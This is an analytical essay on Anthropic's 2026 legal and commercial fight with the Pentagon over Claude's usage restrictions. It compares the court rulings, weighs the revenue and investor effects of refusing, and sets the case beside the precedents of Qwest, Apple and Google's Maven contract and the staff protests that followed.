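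By then the Justice Department had retreated from much of what Hegseth had announced. Its lawyers told Lin that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

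Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same without the speech.

The best evidence of motive was Emil Michael's four-page memo of March 2, which contained the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a say in operations, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But he also complained that the company had used the talks for public relations and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records until after the dispute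 became public.

The government replied that it would have judged Anthropic just as risky if the company had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting the company security clearances. In another filing, the government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that signing would not have prevented the designation. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24, in which he told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting his terms.

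### Officials who kept dealing with Anthropic

Lin gave much weight to what officials did after declaring Anthropic a danger. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding and fixing security flaws. The press reported that month that the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use it. The government did not explain to Lin why it would deal with a company it feared might commit sabotage.

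It could have offered a reasonable explanation. An agency may distrust a supplier in combat and still want its help with defensive security work, particularly if no competitor has an equally good model. This explanation works better for NASA than for the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon and handles some of its most sensitive information. It does not explain Michael's email, because he was still trying to put Claude into military use.

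The breadth of the measures also weakened the government's case. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal housing finance regulator moved to cut off Claude, although none of them runs military operations. Lin concluded that officials had used sovereign power, not just a buyer's power, to make a public example of a critic. She would have ruled for Anthropic even under the more lenient test that courts apply when the government acts as a customer.

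She found other violations too. The government had acted without warning Anthropic or giving it a chance to respond, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing. With a chance to respond, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's central assumption that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. By August, the government no longer defended that assumption. The § 3252 designation also failed because Congress had aimed that law at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed a less intrusive alternative.

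The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no steps or only temporary ones. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued against her judgment the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that invoking national security should not end a court's review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good argument for removing Claude from military systems, but it does not explain why the Department of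 Veterans Affairs had to stop using it.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. Lin's injunction never got Anthropic back into defence contracts because the FASCSA designation, which she had no power to review, stayed in force throughout.

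Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld that designation on September 25. Their reading of the statute depended on the word "manipulate", which they gave a broad dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control something, as a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks.

The supplier's motive then doesn't matter, because software that stops during a battle does the same harm whether its maker acted from conscience or malice, and an agency has to plan for that failure. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited the dispute over a recent overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

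The government's best-known example of such a refusal was weak. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nobody at the agency had suspected malice. But the majority reads FASCSA to mean that a restriction imposed without malice can still be a supply-chain risk.

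Katsas and Rao had already shown sympathy for the government at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But every large language model is unpredictable in this sense, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than its competitors' models. The difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

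On the constitutional claim, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but denied that the advocacy had caused the exclusion. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January 2026. It acted only when he finally refused its terms. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". The majority gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, most of which they tied to the same refusal.

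They also found that the Pentagon had treated the company fairly by notifying it promptly and then letting it contest the exclusion. That process was slow, and Anthropic did not report receiving the Pentagon's reconsideration decision until June 4, three months after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

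Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had not given Hegseth this power, so she did not need to decide whether he had retaliated. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function, and she read it as covering similar deliberate and deceptive acts. She also pointed to the history of the law, which Congress had passed after warnings from the intelligence agencies (Reason, *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected*, 2026).

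Her reading seems more natural. Every software company decides what its product will and will not do, so under the majority's definition almost any limit a buyer dislikes could count as manipulation. It is also hard to see why Congress would have included "maliciously" in the list if motive made no difference. The lawyer Kevin Frazier made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different threat.

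The differences between the two statutes give the majority some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". Congress may have wanted a broader power, but it may equally have wanted only to cover saboteurs without the government having to prove whom they worked for.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling for contractors because of the uncertainty it creates. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case, so its reaction is unsurprising. But in April, before the ruling, a source in the contracting industry had told Kelley that companies feared losing work over past decisions or public positions, however well they had done the job.

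### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since they were interpreting different words. They also judged different measures. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

| Measure against Anthropic | What it stopped | Position in early December 2026 |
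|---|---|---|
| Pentagon switches supplier | The Pentagon's own use of Claude | Lawful, and Anthropic does not contest it |
| Trump's order of February 27 | Use by every federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban of February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
| § 3252 designation | Use in national security systems | Lin set it aside |
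| FASCSA designation | Use in the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Michael's memorandum mentions both the contract terms and the press, so each court could find support for its answer. They also applied different rules about who must prove what, which can decide a case when officials have several motives. Lin required only that Anthropic's speech be a substantial motive, and then put the burden on the government to show it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit asked Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

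Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition that same February on ethical grounds, said nothing publicly, and suffered no known penalty. This fits Lin's view that publicity was what angered officials. But the comparison is only partial, because the military did not yet depend on Google for that work, and Google had not tried to set terms for a system already in use.

The majority's account, even if correct, does not clear the Pentagon of retaliation in the wider sense. The majority found that officials had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and thought this was a sensible precaution because the refusal showed that Claude might not do what the military needed. The First Amendment offers little protection to a company that disputes this, because the company is objecting to punishment for refusing to sign something. Its main protection is the wording of the statute,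 which the majority read very broadly.

Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the advance warning Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition as of November 20, when Morse wrote, and does not appear to have ruled since.

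### The export order of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 raised the same suspicion of punishment, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic said officials were worried about reports of "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company thought the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons.

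Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that the most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this Act, the department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters about selling chips to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and no earlier letter had been so broad.

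Anthropic complied by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Lutnick lifted the restriction on June 30, after the company promised more security work and help with protocols for future models.

People who saw the order as leverage noted that the government had singled out a company it was already fighting in court. The government had also spent the previous year boasting of how little it restricted American AI. The order was a poor fit for the problem, because American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. And because the department kept its reasons secret, outsiders could not check whether it would have sent the same letter to a competitor with the same weakness.

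The security explanation has better evidence. Officials had reason to fear what a foreign intelligence service could do with the models, and export law let them act quickly, though it covered only foreigners. They lifted the order after 18 days in return for commitments that all concerned security. None of the reported terms required Anthropic to drop its lawsuits or accept the Pentagon's contract language. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon. That suggests a general worry about powerful models, although officials made a polite request of OpenAI and threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. The earlier quarrel may have affected how harshly officials acted without being the reason they acted.

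### Obeying in June and refusing in February

By obeying, Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, whereas its dispute with the Pentagon is still in court after nine months. By the end of June, it was also working with the government on rules for future releases, and it might use that access to influence the rules.

But obeying did not settle whether Commerce has the power to shut down a model by letter, and Anthropic has left it to a customer to challenge that claim in court. Its refusal in February did produce law, some of it bad for the company and its competitors. Lin's judgment limits what officials can do to a supplier that criticises them. The D.C. Circuit's decision, if it stands, lets officials exclude a supplier without showing any hostile intent. Before Anthropic sued, it was unclear whether they had that power.

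The two demands were also very different. In June nobody asked Anthropic to give up a red line, and a company that advertises its concern for safety could promise more security work without embarrassment. The June outcome therefore doesn't show that obeying the Pentagon in February would have gone equally well.

### Qwest and the NSA

Qwest, a Denver telephone company, is the usual example of an American firm that lost government business after refusing a request. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, met NSA officials on February 27, 2001, when Qwest was hoping for work on Groundbreaker, a large project to outsource the agency's office computers and telephones. In court papers that became public in October 2007, he said the agency had also made a request his lawyers considered illegal. He said that he refused and that the NSA then withheld contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

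The meeting is well documented, as is the NSA's award of the Groundbreaker contract that July to a group led by another company. There is also good evidence of a second refusal. In 2006 USA Today reported that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records after the September 11, 2001, attacks, while other large telephone companies had cooperated. Nacchio's lawyer confirmed the refusal, saying officials had no warrant and did not want to seek one.

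The evidence that the first refusal led to the lost contracts comes mainly from Nacchio, who needed the claim for his criminal defense. Prosecutors had charged him with selling Qwest shares in 2001 while he knew that the company would miss its financial targets. He answered that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government work. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007. The judge had kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, so no court decided whether the NSA had punished Qwest or just preferred another bidder.

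If Nacchio was right, the NSA retaliated just by declining to buy, withholding one contract to punish Qwest for refusing an unrelated request. A government with thousands of contracts to award can do this without issuing an order or giving a reason, and the company may never be able to prove it. Anthropic could at least show Judge Lin the president's posts and a signed memorandum as evidence.

Congress later protected the companies that had cooperated from about 40 lawsuits their customers had filed over the surveillance. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which also preserved Yahoo's right to challenge directives, required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that officials had assured a company in writing that the program was lawful and authorised by the president. A federal judge dismissed most of the suits in June 2009.

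The case for this immunity was respectable. The companies had acted in a national emergency and could not check secret facts, and a ruinous judgment would have made them hesitate in the next crisis. But earlier privacy laws had made telephone companies liable so that they would hesitate when officials arrived without a warrant. Qwest had done what those laws encouraged and gained nothing, while its competitors kept their government business and escaped the lawsuits.

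## What refusal cost and earned the companies

The direct cost of refusing a customer's terms is what the customer would have paid for the disputed work, which was small for Anthropic. A company can also lose other customers and investors who fear the government's reaction. Anthropic told a judge in March 2026 that this indirect cost could reach billions of dollars. A refusal can also attract new users and improve a company's reputation. Only the direct cost is on record, because nobody knows what other customers, investors and users would have done without the dispute.

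### What the Pentagon contract was worth

The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement works out at $100 million a year. In February 2026, shortly before the refusal, the company's run-rate revenue was $14 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. (Run-rate revenue usually means recent revenue scaled up to a full year, though companies define it differently.) The contract's share of it was:

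$100 million ÷ $14,000 million = 0.7 percent

By the same figures, if the Pentagon paid Anthropic $100 million a year, the company's other customers paid about $13.9 billion. Losing 0.72 percent of that, or one dollar in every 139, would have cost Anthropic as much as losing the contract. This counts other government agencies as commercial customers, which makes little difference to the result.

Anthropic estimated a higher direct loss. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. At $150 million a year, the break-even point rises to 1.1 percent.

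Growth had made the contract a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Those figures imply that the contract was worth about 3 percent of annualised revenue when Anthropic signed it. By late May 2026 the run rate was $47 billion. It had risen by more than $300 million a day since mid-February, so Anthropic was adding the contract's annual value to its run rate about every eight hours.

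### The billions claimed in court

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He had adjusted for how likely each customer was to interpret Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company as broadly as possible. He expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon.

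The Standard lists the evidence that the company's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, offered:

- A partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in revenue.
- The dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology firm cut another from $10 million to $5 million.
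- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the dispute meant for them.

Losing all of this business would have cost Anthropic about $300 million. That is three times the contract's annual value, but less than a sixth of $2 billion, the minimum implied by Rao's "multiple billions". The rest of his figure was a forecast of how frightened customers would become. He had a reason to forecast high, because a company seeking an injunction has to show serious harm that a later payment could not repair.

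Even so, the forecast had some basis. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it runs on. Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that businesses would now put "pencils down" on Claude projects. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said a real ban on dealing with the Pentagon's suppliers would be "a death blow". Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Losing one of them could have cost several times as much as losing the Pentagon contract.

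Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's ban after 27 days. Rao had described what would happen if the government's actions stood, but most of them did not, so Anthropic's later growth does not prove him wrong. That growth is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's expectation that the remaining designation would do limited financial damage.

In its prospectus that autumn, Anthropic still warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company thought customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from later lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that the losses happened.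 Sales appear to have grown instead, since Sacra reports that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

### Investors

Anthropic lost at least one investor because of the dispute. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The day after Hegseth's post, Fortune (2026) reported fears that Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which all do business with the military, would have to sell their stakes. Few other investors could have replaced them.

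Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. It went public in November at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Run-rate revenue was about $81 billion by October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). On December 3, the company's market value was close to $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026).

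| Date in 2026 | Latest run-rate revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12, before the refusal | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| Late May | $47 billion | $965 billion | 21 |
| November 18, share offering | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion | 19 |
| December 3 | $81 billion | $2.2 trillion | 27 |

(Press reports also give lower valuations. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, apparently leaves out shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.)

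The last column is a rough test of whether investors marked Anthropic down for its quarrel with the government. They paid less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February, which might reflect political risk. But this ratio often falls as a company gets bigger, because fast growth is harder to sustain. By December it was back to 27, although Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Swings in the share price could also easily hide a discount for political risk. The shares rose 64 percent in the six trading days to December 3, and Sina Finance attributes part of the volatility to how few of them are available to trade.

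Outside shareholders would struggle to stop Anthropic from refusing again. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission against its shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders who dislike its politics can sell their shares, but that would only lower the share price.

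### Claude's rise in the App Store

On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to LightSource. The dispute is the obvious explanation, given the timing. Some of the new users may also have been leaving OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, so OpenAI's decision probably contributed to the surge. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, promising to keep Claude ad-free.

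An app's rank reflects a burst of downloads and does not show how many people stayed or paid. But Anthropic needed relatively few new paying subscribers to replace the Pentagon contract's revenue. The basic Claude subscription costs $20 a month, so about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year would bring in $100 million, as much as the contract at its maximum. That is about 1% of the roughly 40 million smaller customers Anthropic had in the year to September 2026, by Sacra's count. New subscribers quite likely replaced the contract's revenue, though Anthropic has not published the figures that would confirm it.

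The surge could not explain most of the company's growth, because subscriptions of every kind brought in 21 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 79 percent came from customers who pay for usage, mostly developers and businesses. These customers are less likely than the public to choose a supplier out of admiration, and more likely to worry about a government blacklist.

### Why growth after a refusal proves little

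Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion to $81 billion in the eight and a half months after its February funding round. It was already climbing steeply before the round, so this growth doesn't prove that the refusal helped the business. The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It therefore grew by about 37 percent a month in the six weeks before the round. From then until late May, it grew by about 42 percent a month.

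If the earlier pace had continued, the run rate in late May would have been about $41 billion instead of $47 billion. The refusal might explain the extra $6 billion, but so might new products or the unreliability of a trend based on six weeks. Growth then slowed to about 17 percent a month by the end of July and to less than 8 percent a month by October. There is as much reason to blame the dispute for this slowdown as to credit it for the extra growth in spring.

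Anthropic's products better explain most of the growth. Futurum Group attributes it mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, and Anthropic released several new models during the year. Its price cuts left revenue about $600 million lower between the second and third quarters than it would otherwise have been, several times the effect of losing the Pentagon as a customer.

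Competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms also grew. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that month. Revenue is harder to compare because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners, while some competitors count only their own share. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger than theirs for the same amount of business.

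Anthropic could answer much of this from its own records. It could compare customers that sell to the Pentagon with similar customers that do not, before and after February 27. If the Pentagon suppliers' spending with Anthropic grew more slowly, the gap would be a fair estimate of the business the government scared away. To measure the gain, the company could check how many people who subscribed in the week after the refusal were still paying six months later, and compare the United States with countries where the dispute got less attention.

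The D.C. Circuit will soon decide whether to rehear the case, and investors can now react within minutes. If Anthropic's shares move sharply while those of other AI companies do not, the difference will give outsiders a rough estimate of how much investors think the designation costs the company.

### Apple after 2016 and Google after 2018

Apple's sales fell after it refused the FBI, but the timing alone does not show that the refusal drove customers away. Its revenue for January to March 2016 was $50.6 billion, 13 percent less than a year earlier and its first quarterly decline in 13 years. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of the company that February.

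Apple's revenue fell after it refused the FBI's demand in 2016, but the company had already forecast revenue of $50 billion to $53 billion on January 26, three weeks before Judge Pym signed her order. The fall came from weak sales in China and a comparison with unusually strong iPhone 6 sales the year before. Annual revenue passed its earlier peak in 2018, but there is no more reason to credit the refusal with the recovery than to blame it for the fall. Apple also had little to lose directly, since the FBI had no large contract to cancel.

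Google's $9 million Maven contract was trivial for a company whose parent had revenue of almost $137 billion in 2018. Its potential mattered more, since emails leaked that year indicated the work could grow to $250 million a year.

The refusal did not keep Google out of defence work for long. The Pentagon cancelled the single-vendor JEDI contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders under a replacement worth up to $9 billion. Google's pledge not to build weapons was still in force, so the Pentagon evidently did not hold it against the company. In December 2025 Gemini became the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Google does not publish its defence revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much more it would have earned by staying in Maven.

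### Whether a smaller company could afford it

All three companies were rich, and the disputed work was a tiny part of their business. But suppose Halden, the invented satellite-software firm, has $40 million in annual revenue, $10 million of it from the interior ministry. If it refused, it would immediately lose a quarter of its revenue, and its other business would have to grow by a third to make up for the loss.

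Timing would be the bigger problem for Halden. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round, 300 times the contract's annual value, 15 days before its deadline, so it could pay its lawyers and wait for a judge. If a government told Halden's customers to stop dealing with it, even a 27-day wait for a ruling might be too long, because a few large customers could leave and its bank might call in a loan. A ruling in Halden's favour would not necessarily bring the customers back.

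Halden would also gain less from the publicity. Millions of people could show support for Anthropic by downloading a free app, but hardly anyone needs software for reading satellite images, and Halden's buyers would be companies with cautious legal departments.

The cost of refusing depends on a firm's customers and competitors as well as its size. A small firm that sells almost nothing to the government or its contractors can turn down a contract at little cost, and one with a product that officials cannot get elsewhere may keep the ministry as a customer. Firms that depend on government work and have competitors ready to replace them are in the weakest position.

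## What refusal meant for staff

An AI company can often replace lost revenue faster than it can replace its best researchers, whom competitors are always trying to hire. Employees can push a reluctant company into refusing, reward it for refusing by joining or staying, or lose their jobs or careers over the refusal.

Staff protests leave a good record because employees sign petitions and talk to reporters. AI companies publish almost nothing about who joins, who leaves and why. As a result, there is much more evidence about whether employees cause companies to refuse government demands than about whether refusing helps companies attract and keep employees.

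### The protest that ended Google's Maven contract

Google's refusal in 2018 began with its employees, whereas the chief executives of Apple and Anthropic seem to have refused without any employee campaign. After Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven that March, employees used an internal petition to ask chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by April, according to Fortune (2018). By mid-May, about a dozen employees had resigned and nearly 4,000 had signed, almost 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

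Gizmodo (2018) called the resignations of a dozen Google employees over a Pentagon drone contract the company's first known mass resignations over a business decision. Google could easily spare a dozen people, but one employee's reason for leaving should have worried its recruiters. *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (Common Dreams, 2018) reports that this employee had realised they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company.

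Less than three weeks after the resignations became public, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The employees' objections were probably the main cause, though Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, says only that they "contributed" to the decision. Google's leaders had resisted at first, and there is no sign that they were planning to leave Maven before the petition. The decision was easier because the contract was small and the Pentagon did not threaten to punish the company. The employees got less than they had asked for, since Google served out the contract and kept the right to do other military work.

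Senior defence officials criticised Google for failing to support national security while continuing to work in China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The democratic objection to corporate red lines also applies to petitions, because voters chose neither Google's chief executive nor 4,000 of its engineers. An engineer who resigns decides only about their own work, but engineers who petition ask the company to decide for every colleague, including those who would gladly help the military.

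### The letters and the court brief of 2026

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signers thought the Pentagon was setting the companies against each other, and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

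The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They checked that each signer was a current employee but let people sign anonymously, and about half did, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports. The February 28 split by company comes from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

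| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, evening | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| About February 27 | Almost 400 | More than 50 | More than 450 |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| By March 10 | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly 900 |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total at nearly 1,000 signers. The February 28 signers were about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees and about 1 percent of OpenAI's staff, which Axios estimated at fewer than 10,000. This comparison makes OpenAI's participation look relatively higher than it was, because most people at Alphabet do not work on AI.

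The letter did not stop OpenAI from signing with the Pentagon, but the protests helped push Altman to seek the surveillance amendment. He also apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The amendment was the clearest success for AI company staff in 2026, although customers who boycotted ChatGPT also contributed to it.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

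On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness in AI. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

Dean's signature on the brief may have mattered more to the Pentagon than to the judge. The New York Times reported on March 18 that some officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the brief added to their fear that it might back out again. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who had asked Dean to sign, quotes that report in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) and thinks the brief helped stall Google's negotiations. If he is right, a protest eight years earlier was still affecting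 how the Pentagon chose its suppliers, but it delayed Google's deal by a few weeks at most.

### Google's answer to its employees

On April 27, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

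News of the signed contract came out the same day. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied in a memo to staff on April 28. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" but did not confirm that the contract existed (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, said the main response to employees' worries had been to encourage them to trust leadership to sign good contracts (The Next Web). By early May, around 1,000 people had signed the letter, about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's staff.

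Turner had tried a different approach, organising a private petition that asked Dean to fight for the same limits as Anthropic's. He reasoned that Google could absorb the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers but not of a few stars, and perhaps not of Dean alone. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner says about 250 colleagues signed the petition. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* cites an earlier New York Times count of more than 100.

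He also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body under the chief scientist. The proposal would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, sent him to two senior policy staff, who never assessed the proposal, according to Turner. Senior managers had repeatedly assured him that Google would not accept "all lawful use".

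Turner resigned in June. Dean left in August, but neither he nor Google has publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave over the deal, because the contract contains no binding concessions. Turner is guessing, since Dean could have made a threat that failed.

### Why the pressure failed in 2026

Fortune interviewed current and former Google employees in the week after the deal. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining power. She added that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never announced it internally.

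Closed channels and secrecy help explain why the share of staff who signed was roughly a tenth of what it had been in 2018. Layoffs are a less convincing explanation for the AI researchers, who had plenty of other offers. DeepMind was paying large bonuses to keep some of them. Google would have had to take them seriously if many had threatened to leave, but few seem to have done so.

Employees may also have become more willing to work with the military. Eight years of rivalry with China and a long war in Ukraine could have changed minds, and some people who joined Google after 2018 may never have objected. Nobody appears to have published a survey of Google's staff on this, and employees who wanted the Pentagon contract don't seem to have organised a letter of their own. The 99 percent who signed nothing must include supporters of the deal as well as people who were afraid, busy or unaware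 of it.

Pichai was chief executive in both years, so the difference owes more to a change in the leaders' views than to a change of management. In 2018 Hassabis signed the same pledge as Dean, but in February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that removed Google's ban on weapons work. The Pentagon punished Anthropic a year later, so Google's leaders were moving towards military work before they had any reason to fear a designation.

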